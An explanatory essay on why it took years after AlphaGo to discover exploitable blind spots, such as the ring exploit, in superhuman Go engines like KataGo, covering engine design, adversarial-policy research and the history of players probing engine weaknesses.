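# Why it took years to find exploitable blind spots in superhuman Go engines

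## Go engines, their flaws and the delay to be explained

A Go engine is a computer program that plays the board game Go. Since 2016–2017 the best engines have been superhuman, meaning they beat the strongest human players in ordinary games. In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) presented a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest engine the public could download. Human amateurs easily beat this program, yet it eventually won nearly every game against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, then learned the method from the program's games and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

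To carry out the plan, the attacker builds a small group of stones inside the engine's area and lets the engine surround it. The attacker then surrounds the engine's stones and captures the ring they form while the engine plays elsewhere. A beginner can follow each step on a board, but carrying out the plan is harder. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 explainer that sets the plan out as a recipe, warns that most readers would fail with it and puts Pelrine at about 6 dan, a high amateur rank. Even so, thousands of people play at that level or above it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used the flaw to win.

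### The rules of Go

Players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if it cannot escape capture. Two opposing groups that surround each other and lack two eyes are in a capturing race, which the side with more liberties usually wins.

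A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins. Human players agree on which of the remaining stones are dead, but programs need a mechanical rule. Under the rule KataGo used most in training, stones stay on the board and count unless an algorithm can guarantee that they are dead (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*).

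Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner and improve to 1 kyu, then continue from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate dan scale. To even out a game, the weaker player can start with handicap stones already on the board, customarily up to nine. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

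### How an engine chooses a move

Today's strong engines follow the design of AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2017. Its core is a neural network, a function with millions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a board position, one part of the network, called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. The other part, called the value network, estimates the chance of winning from that position.

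A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead. It starts from the current position and repeats a short cycle. First it walks down through moves that it has already examined, taking at each step the move *a* with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average estimate for the positions examined after move a, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move, N and n(a) are the numbers of visits to the position at hand and to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the search takes the value network's estimate of it and updates the averages along the path. Each such cycle counts as one visit. When the visits run out, the engine normally plays the most visited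 move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like one of Europe's hundred best players without any search, and that 512 visits per move make it superhuman.

The network learns from self-play. The engine plays a great many games against itself, and for each position training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. In this formula v is the estimated result and z the actual one, while p(a) is the policy network's probability for a move and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave it. The network thus learns to predict what a search would choose and who will win. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round. KataGo adds refinements that save computation but keeps this loop.

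### Why strong average play leaves room for blind spots

Training reduces the average error over the positions that self-play produces. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, the squared error on a single position cannot exceed 1, so a kind of position that makes up one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average, even if the network gets every instance wrong. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct such errors. David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings of stones that are not already safe probably arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games.

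Search only partly corrects the value network's errors, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. If the network evaluates a type of position wrongly, the search repeats the error at thousands of points in the tree, and it recovers only when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. Extra visits made KataGo harder to beat, but Wang and colleagues' adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games against it at ten million visits per move, far more than engines use in practice.

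Wu had shown in 2019 how much an engine's ability depends on the positions it trains on. On the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that employed him, he described an experiment with problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players regard the problem as the hardest ever composed in Go, and every engine of the day almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. Wu trained KataGo for another week on 28 graphics processors, with about 70 percent of the games starting from positions in the problem. Afterwards KataGo handled it well and proposed new moves in the main line. The learning method had barely changed, so the earlier failure came largely from training on ordinary games. In the same post, Wu listed "blind spots of specific unusual shapes" among the known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman engines.

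Game theory measures a player's worst case by its exploitability, the gap between the result that perfect play would secure and the result the player gets against the opponent best suited to beat it. This is written v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is the value of the game, π is the player's strategy, and b(π) is the best reply to it. Wins against professionals reveal little about an engine's exploitability, since professionals do not play the best reply to that engine. The measure is crude for a game like Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win, which is close to measuring how hard a flaw is to find.

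There were good reasons to expect a small gap. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. According to Wang and colleagues, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that players of games like Go rank more consistently as their skill rises, so a weak player should hardly ever beat a very strong one. But real training runs stop well short of the ideal, and the adversary violated the expected ranking by beating KataGo while losing to amateurs.

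### From AlphaGo to the ring exploit

In March 2016 DeepMind's first strong engine, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A later version won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. The company never released these engines for others to run, so programmers elsewhere rebuilt the design from the published papers. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto launched Leela Zero that October, but its network started untrained and needed months of games on volunteers' computers to become strong.

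Facebook then open-sourced its engine, ELF OpenGo, releasing both the code and the trained network (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). *ELF OpenGo* (Ma, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first open-source engine to demonstrate superhuman play convincingly, citing its 20 wins in 20 games against top professionals. KataGo followed in February 2019 and by that summer had reached ELF OpenGo's level with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

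Also in 2019, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues) presented a method for finding flaws in such systems, though not in Go. The researchers used simulated robots that had learned to wrestle, block and kick through self-play. They chose one robot as the victim and stopped its learning. An opponent that no longer learns behaves like any other part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can search for whatever defeats it. In a game where one robot must get past another, the adversary learned to lie contorted on the ground and won 86 percent of the time, against 47 percent for a normal opponent. When the victim could not see the adversary, the victim won 99 percent of the time. The adversary therefore won by putting the victim in situations that its network handled badly, and it needed less than 3 percent of the victim's training time to learn how.

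Timbers and colleagues brought this idea closer to Go in April 2020. Their adversary used tree search and drew the victim's replies from the victim's own policy. In Go, they had then tried it only on weak players. By the time a later version of the work reported wins against a copy of AlphaZero, Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo.

The first version of the attack on KataGo disappointed many players because its adversary won by luring the engine into passing too early under the computer scoring rule. On 30 November 2022, a note in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed to a new version with much better attacks. That version contained the ring exploit, so 30 November is a reasonable date for the exploit's public appearance.

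| Date | Event | Time until the ring exploit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 6 years 8 months |
| October 2017 | DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero; Leela Zero starts | 5 years 1 month |
| 2 May 2018 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo | 4 years 7 months |
| 27 February 2019 | Wu releases KataGo | 3 years 9 months |
| May 2019 | Gleave and colleagues publish their method | 3 years 6 months |
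| April 2020 | Timbers and colleagues add tree search | 2 years 7 months |
| November 2022 | First attack paper, with the passing trick | under a month |
| 30 November 2022 | Forum note on the ring exploit | – |
| February 2023 | Newspapers report Pelrine's wins | – |

The delay was six years and eight months if the Lee Sedol match showed that AlphaGo was superhuman, or about five years and eleven months if only the 60 online wins showed it. Either figure is an upper limit, because outsiders could not examine AlphaGo and nobody outside DeepMind can say whether the 2016 version had the flaw.

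The delay is about four years and seven months if counted from ELF OpenGo, the first superhuman engine that anyone with suitable hardware could run. This measure is better supported because ELF OpenGo had the flaw. Wu later tested ring positions on three independent engines, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged the positions badly.

Counting from the first published method gives a delay of three and a half years, or two years and seven months if the method must include tree search. This count comes closest to measuring how long a capable team left a known technique unused on an obvious target. It also assumes that a trained adversary was necessary, which some people dispute.

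### Six possible causes

In a simple model where people make n serious attempts a year to break an engine, and each has a chance q of exposing the flaw, the expected wait is about 1/(n·q) years. Some causes of the delay lower n, and others lower q.

**Rarity** is how seldom the faulty kind of position arises when nobody is trying to create it. Counting such positions in large collections of ordinary games would measure it, and the case for this explanation is stronger if people found common flaws early and uncommon ones late. Wu's estimate supports it, as does his remark that a notable ring appears in top professional play only every few years and then makes news among Go commentators. But even at a rate of one game in ten thousand, a million games would contain a hundred rings. Rarity therefore better explains why nobody found the exploit by accident than why nobody who looked for it found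 it.

**Access** is what outsiders could do with an engine, whether only watch its games, play against it, or run a copy and feed it any position they liked. Wang and colleagues needed to run a copy to train their adversary. If lack of access was the main cause of the delay, flaws should have surfaced soon after a release. Years passed after May 2018, which counts against this explanation, though lack of access could explain the whole delay before that date.

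**Deference** means accepting an engine's judgment without testing it, because of its record. Lee Sedol called the machines an "entity that cannot be defeated", and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors had robustly learned basics such as liberties and living groups. Recollections are weak evidence, since people tend to overstate what they used to believe after a surprise. Statements from before the discovery are better evidence, and there is one from between the passing trick and the ring exploit, when the player who started the forum thread hoped for a true attack on KataGo but doubted that one was possible. The best evidence would be behaviour, such as tests that people declined to run or odd results that they explained away. Wu, who knew KataGo best, listed weaknesses in 2019, which shows that deference was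 far from universal.

**Search habits** are the kinds of positions and moves that people tried when they tested an engine. A strong player who tests an engine with good moves stays close to the positions that self-play has covered best. Records of what testers played could distinguish this explanation from deference, because deference would lead to few tests, while search habits would lead to many tests in the wrong places.

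**Incentives** are the money, rank, publications or esteem that someone could gain by finding a flaw. Prizes and public challenges in other games offer a comparison. If those rewards led people to find flaws quickly, the lack of rewards in Go would explain more of the delay. One player in the same thread complained that the researchers "could've just trained a program to play Go well instead", which suggests that some of the community gave little credit for breaking an engine. Deference is a separate factor because it lowers people's estimate of their chance of success, not the reward for it.

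**Tools** are the methods, software and computing power that a search requires. The adversary that found the ring exploit used the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 14 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked, and it would have taken a hobbyist with one V100 about six years. Tools look decisive if discovery came soon after a method became available and affordable, and if earlier searches without that method failed. They look less decisive if people could have found the same exploit by hand. Players in the forum thread worked out the technique from the adversary's games, and one soon used it to beat a weak setting of KataGo, but they already knew that an exploit existed.

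The effects of these causes multiply, so their shares of the delay need not add up to the whole. If a prize alone would have brought the discovery forward by two years, and cheaper computation alone would have done the same, each accounts for the full two years. Comparing cases can separate the causes only where one changes while the others stay roughly fixed. AlphaGo and ELF OpenGo come fairly close to this, because both were superhuman engines of the same family but outsiders could run only ELF OpenGo.

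## AlphaGo, 2016 to 2017: a flaw seen in public and an engine outsiders could not test

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016 because of a kind of misjudgment that its builders at DeepMind already knew about. Outsiders saw this misjudgment once and never had a copy of the engine to reproduce it with.

### Game 4 and move 78

Lee lost the first three games, but he was already probing for weaknesses. In the third, he created a double ko, two places where the players can keep recapturing, because no earlier program had handled one correctly. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *AlphaGo, AlphaZero, and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that AlphaGo handled it perfectly.

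In the fourth game, on 13 March, Lee played White and AlphaGo had the better position for the first half. Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves. The professional player and commentator Michael Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant" in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted during the game that the value network's estimate was around 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87, according to WFDD's *After three losses master Go player scores win against computer*.

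Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 does not win against correct play. When AI Sensei reviewed the game in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo kept a comfortable lead after the wedge. Some players suspected this on the day, and one reasoned in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) that if the right answer refutes the move, "it must be a real flaw in Alphago's program".

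Yuandong Tian, who was building the Go engine DarkForest at Facebook, tried to explain the error from DeepMind's published paper and the public games. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016) reports that DarkForest's policy network ranked move 78 31st. If AlphaGo's network rated it similarly, the search would have spent few visits on it before Lee played it. That would explain why the search overlooked the move, but not why AlphaGo's estimate stayed high over the next several moves. Tian suspected that the value network caused the high estimate. It was trained on self-play games in which both sides often blundered in capturing races and in judging which groups were alive, so the game results were sometimes wrong. This version of AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing them out quickly to the end, but as far as Tian knew, it gave the value network half the weight, so the playouts could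 not cancel a large error.

DeepMind's Aja Huang offered similar guesses in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. According to notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang's slide gave two possible reasons, each with a question mark: the right answer lay too deep in the search tree, or the training set held too few similar positions.

### How DeepMind looked for such errors

In the podcast interview, Silver said that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge that persisted for tens of moves. The team knew this before the match. AlphaGo otherwise seemed to play far above any human, so Silver predicted a 4–1 result. If each game has a one-in-five chance of a delusion and AlphaGo loses every game with one, its chance of losing at least one of five games is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

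AlphaGo's rating suggested a much smaller risk. DeepMind rated the version that played Lee at about 4,500 points, which Tian converts to a win rate of 99 to 100 percent. At 99 percent, Lee would win a game in only about one match in twenty. Tian pointed out that the rating came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which could all share a flaw that none of them punished. People were unlikely to notice it either, because they could no longer recognise weak moves at that level. DeepMind also measured improvement through self-play when it tuned the engine before the match. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) reports that new settings raised the self-play win rate from 50 to 66.5 percent.

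After game 4, Silver cancelled the next day's activities and the team searched for bugs but found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou later told IT Brew, for *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), that the bug was Lee's clever move. This is consistent with Silver's account, since a program can run exactly as written while its trained network misjudges a position.

During game 5 the team became convinced that AlphaGo was suffering another delusion. The engine predicted a win throughout, and it won after 280 moves. Silver concluded that "you have to have faith in your systems" once they judge better than their designers. But trusting AlphaGo two days earlier would have misled the team, because its estimate of its chance of winning had stayed high after its mistake.

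At Leiden, Huang said the latest version no longer had the problem and now answered move 78 correctly. A listener asked how many similar flaws remained in the network, but testing one position could not answer that.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in October 2017, Silver said that the team had tried many ways to fix delusions before "finally erasing these issues" with more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training done through self-play. But self-play corrects a misjudgment only if a game reaches the position where it occurs and the opposing side exploits the error.

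DeepMind may also have built something closer to an attacker. At a talk in Cambridge in March 2017, Hassabis described an "anti-AlphaGo" the team had developed after the Lee match. According to an attendee's summary in the thread *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)*, the anti-AlphaGo picked moves that AlphaGo did not explore, to fill gaps in its training. The attendee did not know whether this had fixed the mistake after move 78.

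Silver's answers on Reddit are hard to reconcile with this. When asked whether DeepMind had steered training towards weaknesses it had detected, he replied, "we never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses". He also called self-play "already somewhat adversarial", because each version looks for a strategy that beats the previous one. Both accounts can be true if the anti-AlphaGo widened the range of training positions without aiming at any known flaw. Neither describes the kind of attack that Wang and colleagues later made on KataGo.

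The record is thin and consists mostly of interview answers and listeners' notes. DeepMind appears never to have published a delusion rate for any later version or a list of positions that AlphaGo misjudged. It clearly looked for errors and reduced them, but it is unknown whether it ever made a determined attempt to attack its own engine.

### What outsiders could learn from the games

Outsiders had fewer than 200 games from the match version and its successors.

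| Games | Number | Limits as evidence of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Match against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 | One opponent |
| Master's online games, around New Year 2017 | 60 | DeepMind named the engine only afterwards, so opponents could hardly prepare for it |
| Match against Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3 | One opponent |
| Self-play games released after the Ke Jie match | 50 | Both sides share the same flaws |
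| AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, October 2017 | 40 | Many come from early, weak stages of training |
| AlphaGo Zero against Master | 20 | DeepMind published only the first 20 of 100 |

Master's 60 wins and the three against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, show that delusions had become much rarer. An engine that still lost one game in five would have had less than one chance in a million of winning 63 in a row. But at the 95 percent confidence level, the streak is compatible with a flaw that made the engine lose up to 4.6 percent of its games, and a rarer flaw could easily have gone unnoticed. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. At that rate, all 178 games would contain fewer than 0.2 of them on average.

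The opponents' choice of moves further limited the evidence about AlphaGo's weaknesses. Ke Jie began the first game with an unusual corner opening that AlphaGo favoured, and Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that he "was playing it at its own game." Such play keeps the game close to the positions the engine handles best.

Even so, a participant in Silver's Reddit session described a problem close to the flaw that surfaced five years later. The participant had watched JueYi, an engine that the Chinese company Tencent had built on DeepMind's published design. In perhaps 10 percent of its games against top professionals, JueYi played elsewhere during a large capturing race and lost an enormous group. The participant suspected that the cause was how the network received its liberty counts. The published design treated all groups with eight or more liberties the same, so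 a race between two groups with about ten each would look undecided whichever was ahead. None of Master's 60 games had shown the problem, and the participant asked what DeepMind had changed.

Silver answered only that AlphaGo Zero had no special features for ladders, a simpler kind of chase, and read them correctly in the games the team had analysed. Another participant asked what AlphaGo's blind spots were and got the same answer. The question about capturing races did not mention rings, and nobody can say whether AlphaGo shared JueYi's weakness. But with a copy of the engine, the participant who asked about capturing races could have set one up and checked the engine's estimate within minutes.

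### An engine with a reputation and no way to test it

DeepMind announced in May 2017 that the Ke Jie summit would be AlphaGo's last match event. In October, Silver wrote that "AlphaGo is retired!" and that the code was too intricate to release, though DeepMind's own researchers could still experiment with it. The teaching tool DeepMind published that December gave AlphaGo's estimates for a fixed set of openings, and users could not enter their own positions. The blog post *DeepMind and AlphaGo* observed that because AlphaGo was retired, nobody knew what other weaknesses might turn up in unusual cases.

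In one Reddit exchange, people relied on their confidence in AlphaGo instead of testing it. A participant asked whether AlphaGo could solve problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which Wu later used to train KataGo. Silver had asked Fan Hui, the professional who advised DeepMind, and reported that "AlphaGo would solve the problem". Another participant asked DeepMind to run the engine on the position and publish the result, but added that "I don't think anyone doubts that it would be able to solve it". DeepMind did not provide a result in the session. AlphaGo may have been able to solve the problem, but the engines of 2019 failed at it before Wu's special training. Because the exchange took place five years before the ring exploit, it is good evidence that a player and a professional who worked with the engine deferred to it, though the evidence covers only a few people.

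In the same session, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar learning method, gave a technical reason for confidence. He wrote that an opponent who leaves familiar positions must usually play moves that the search has already learned to answer, so "the AI will gain an unassailable lead". This argument holds as long as the search can recognise who is ahead, but KataGo's search failed to do so in ring positions.

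The measured strength gaps between versions added to AlphaGo's reputation. At the Ke Jie summit, Silver said that Master could give the version that beat Lee a three-stone handicap, as Andy Okun (2017) reported in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*. Silver warned that such figures need not carry over to games against people. One reason, he said on Reddit, is that an engine trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself.

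When Lee retired in November 2019, he explained that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He was right about ordinary games, but we can't tell from the remark whether anyone had looked for a trick. By then outsiders could download several strong engines.

A month later Lee played three farewell games against HanDol, an engine from the Korean company NHN. In the first, he took a two-stone handicap and won after 92 moves, because HanDol overlooked an ordinary technique for capturing several of its stones. He lost the second game, played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again took two stones. The first game shows that a strong engine could miss something a professional would see, but it does not establish a blind spot, because Lee did not repeat the trick. The handicap may also have contributed to the mistake. Silver had noted that AlphaGo's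 networks had no specific training for handicap games, and an engine without that training starts from positions it has had less training on.

Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo remained the famous one. In October 2026, the journalist Lee Yoon-seo still introduced him in *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* by citing his "lone human victory" over it.

### How much of the delay lack of access explains

For about 26 months after the Lee match, until Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, no outsider could have trained an adversary against a superhuman engine or checked a suspicious position on one. That was roughly a third of the 80 months between the match and the ring exploit.

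Lack of access explains at most about a third of the delay, and possibly almost none of it. If discovery took a fixed period of public access, and the 55 months after ELF OpenGo's release are typical, releasing AlphaGo in March 2016 would have brought the exploit forward by the full 26 months, to about October 2020. If discovery had to wait for the attack method that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues published in 2019, and for someone to devote the necessary computing power to Go, an earlier release would have saved little time.

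The lower end of that range seems more likely. DeepMind's staff had full access to AlphaGo throughout and reported no comparable exploit. However, AlphaGo may not have had the flaw, and DeepMind was not obliged to publish an exploit if it found one. After 2018, access was no longer scarce. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* notes that KataGo was available on all the major Go servers.

AlphaGo's closed status may still have slowed the search indirectly. Players formed their opinion of this family of engines from AlphaGo, which they could not test, and the open engines that followed used the same design. That opinion may have discouraged people from attacking the engines they could run, but the AlphaGo games and interviews are not enough to tell how much this added to the later delay.

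## Ladders and unusual openings: the weaknesses that players did find

Players began finding faults in open engines within three months of Leela Zero's launch in October 2017. Most of these faults were in ordinary tactics and popular openings, and developers fixed several one at a time. Looking for faults was already a habit among Go players, who had been humiliating weak programs since the 1990s.

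### Beating weak programs before 2016

In August 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and 6 dan amateur, gave the program The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap, more than three times the customary maximum, and won by six points. Müller's account, *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, places the game at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe. Many Faces was among the best programs of its day and won the Ing Cup, a major computer tournament, a few months later. Müller first scattered stones around the board to probe for weaknesses, and the program defended well. He then complicated one corner until the program wasted moves on a group it could not rescue. Later he killed a second group, whose two eyes looked safe but depended on each other. Müller thought the program's main mistake was fighting a stronger opponent on even terms when slow, safe moves would have protected its lead.

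On a computer Go mailing list, the program's author, David Fotland, recalled a bet of perhaps five dollars, while Müller remembered only side bets among other people. Everyone expected the task to be hard, so they agreed on three attempts, and Müller won the first. He had not practised such handicaps and attributed the win partly to luck, so the game does not establish a repeatable exploit. Another list member said that beating programs at very high handicaps "was a sport in those days". Müller writes in *Computer Go Game Records* that the professional Janice Kim beat the program HandTalk at an AI conference in 1997 after giving it 25 stones.

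Jean-loup Gailly came closer to a deliberate search for flaws. In 1995 three trainee professionals, each about as strong as a 6 dan amateur, gave HandTalk 13 stones, and two of them lost. In 1998 Gailly, then 5 kyu and so some ten ranks weaker than the trainees, gave it 20 stones and won. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one. But according to computer-go.info, a website that lists games between people and programs, the many games he had spent studying HandTalk's weaknesses mattered more. By the site's estimate, such study can be worth nine stones or more.

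This kind of study became less rewarding from 2008, when the leading programs adopted Monte Carlo methods. These methods relied on random playouts at that time, so a player could no longer be sure that a program would repeat its blunder in the same position. Neural networks removed some of that protection, because a trained network evaluates a given position in much the same way every time. A flaw therefore remains until someone retrains the network.

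### How a ladder works and why networks misread it

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The attacker leaves a stone with one liberty, so that the next move would capture it.
2. The defender extends the stone by one point, and the group now has two liberties.
3. The attacker fills one of them, leaving one liberty again.
4. The defender extends again, at a right angle to the last extension, and the pattern moves diagonally across the board.

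If the ladder reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole group. If it first meets one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker is left with weak, scattered stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether the ladder works. People find it easy to work out the result because each side has only one sensible move at each step.

The networks of this period were convolutional. Each layer combines information about a point with information about its close neighbours, so information about a distant stone needs many layers to cross the board. A five-block network, with the usual two layers per block, can carry it about ten points, but a long ladder crosses most of the 19 lines. A deeper network can reach far enough but must still learn the general rule for ladders. Tian, Ma and colleagues suspect in *ELF OpenGo* that such networks memorise particular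 situations instead.

Ladders are also hard for search. Facebook AI Research (2019) explained that even if the search gives each correct move a high probability, it is unlikely to pick every correct move in a long sequence. At 90 percent per move, it would follow a 30-move ladder correctly only about 4 percent of the time.

Self-play does not reliably expose the error either. By January 2018, Uberdude had pointed in *Leela Zero Stuck* to a game in which Leela Zero got into trouble with a ladder against a person on the Online Go Server. Bill Spight, another player in the thread, suggested that the cause was "mutual blindness", in which neither copy of the engine can determine whether a ladder works, so neither plays it out and the network gets nothing to learn from.

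### What players did with ladders

Leela Zero was then only about as strong as a 1 dan amateur, but the problem persisted as it got stronger. In a thread started by MikeKyle, *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a player called chut wrote that a common corner opening made it "very easy to mislead" Leela Zero into a ladder. Uberdude remembered that Leela Zero tended to assume that ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to assume that they did not. These accounts are anecdotal, and none includes a win rate.

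Some players tested the problem methodically. *How LZ reads out ladders*, written around early 2020 by xela, an Australian 3 dan amateur, tested seven Leela Zero networks of increasing size on a working ladder and a failing one. Each network chose a move for the attacker and for the defender, with 2,000 visits each time. The oldest network failed on the working ladder, although it could already challenge dan-level amateurs. Three medium-sized networks handled that ladder but misjudged the failing one, because the search read a few steps and then stopped. The largest network chose correctly in all four cases, and did so on the failing ladder without any reading.

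Dave Sigaty, another amateur in the thread, soon found an exception to that success. He had a newer network analyse a position in which Black had just played a distant stone that broke the ladder. The search spent three of its 1.3 million visits on Black's escape. When Sigaty played the escaping move, the engine detected the problem within 2,000 visits. A small KataGo network found the right answer to the original position in 252 visits.

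The strongest known test of whether players could win by exploiting ladders came from the four professionals who lost all 20 games to ELF OpenGo. Facebook paid them, offered significant extra incentives for winning and gave them unlimited time to think. In some games the engine's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, which Tian, Ma and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage. Twenty straight losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 14 percent, so exploiting ladders might win an occasional game, but it was not a reliable way to win. The match also suggests that a lack of incentives does not fully explain the delay, since skilled players with a reward for winning did not find the ring exploit, although five games each left them little room to experiment.

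Tian, Ma and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training, and its error rate kept rising and falling. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian said that the team had not solved ladders, and explained that the engine stayed strong because it chose other moves to avoid them.

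### KataGo's hand-coded fix

David Wu removed the basic problem from KataGo by having an ordinary algorithm read the ladders and feeding its results into the network along with the position of the stones. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists 18 inputs that cover the whole board. Three of them mark stones that a ladder can capture on the current turn and on each of the previous two, and a fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder.

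The original AlphaGo already had two ladder inputs, but DeepMind dropped them from AlphaGo Zero to show that an engine could reach the top without hand-made features. The player dfan pointed out in MikeKyle's thread that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had followed AlphaGo Zero, partly to check that its method could be reproduced, so their developers left a known flaw in place for the sake of the experiment. Spight also saw little urgency, asking "why bother?" when programs were improving rapidly without such additions.

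The fix handled plain ladders, but related mistakes remained. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu wrote that KataGo's smaller networks could still misjudge moves that make or break a ladder, and rare positions where playing out a failing ladder is worthwhile. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites them as an imperfection of engines trained this way.

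Wang and colleagues pointed out that this kind of repair works only for flaws that the developer already knows about and can write an algorithm for.

### Large groups, the Flying Dagger and mirror Go

Engines occasionally failed to notice that a very large group was one move from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wang and colleagues report this from discussions with Wu but do not date the first case. In 2019, Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* had already named perceiving large-scale fights as a weakness of modern engines. The mistake could lose a game, but Wang and colleagues describe no consistent pattern behind it.

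KataGo reduces the problem by giving its network three inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties. These inputs don't distinguish between groups with four or more. The network must still compute who is ahead in a race between two large groups, the kind of position that JueYi had misjudged.

The Flying Dagger is a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It begins with an invasion of the corner and branches into very complicated fights, in which one side must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Professionals and amateurs played it in real games, so errors in the engines' analysis mattered to people who studied with engines. It is unclear who noticed the errors first. On 1 January 2021 Wu posted *Flying dagger tesujis*, which explored the opening using analysis from a specially trained engine. He warned that some lines could be outright blind spots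 even for engines.

Wu provided that special training by adding a large collection of Flying Dagger variations to KataGo's self-play. The networks described in *Experimental Neural Nets* then handled the opening significantly better, though still imperfectly. A later test suggests that the added positions were responsible for the improvement. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the ring work, describes a newer engine of a different design that was trained without these positions. When the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, it appeared to have the same weakness. Errors in the opening put the engine at a disadvantage, but the opponent still had to win the rest of the game against a superhuman player.

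Mirror Go is an old human trick in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Engines usually get no training against it. Wang and colleagues say it can occasionally beat an engine but not consistently, because a long game gives the engine many chances to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry. They mention no fix specific to it.

### The Black Hole opening

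In the Black Hole opening, Black leaves the corners to White and builds towards the centre. Most strong players consider this bad for Black, and the engines also rated it poorly. In June 2018 a player called baduk1 made ELF OpenGo start with this opening in a game against Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo estimated its chance of winning from there at 4 percent, but it won by a point and a half.

Uberdude (2018), in *Elf teaches us how to play the black hole vs LeelaZero*, then looked for the reason. At one point, Leela Zero's search had made about 120,000 visits to one reply and only five to the cutting move that ELF OpenGo played. After the cut, Leela Zero's estimate of Black's winning chances rose from about 28 to 35 percent. Uberdude called this "a severe blindspot" and said that plenty of strong human players could have found the move.

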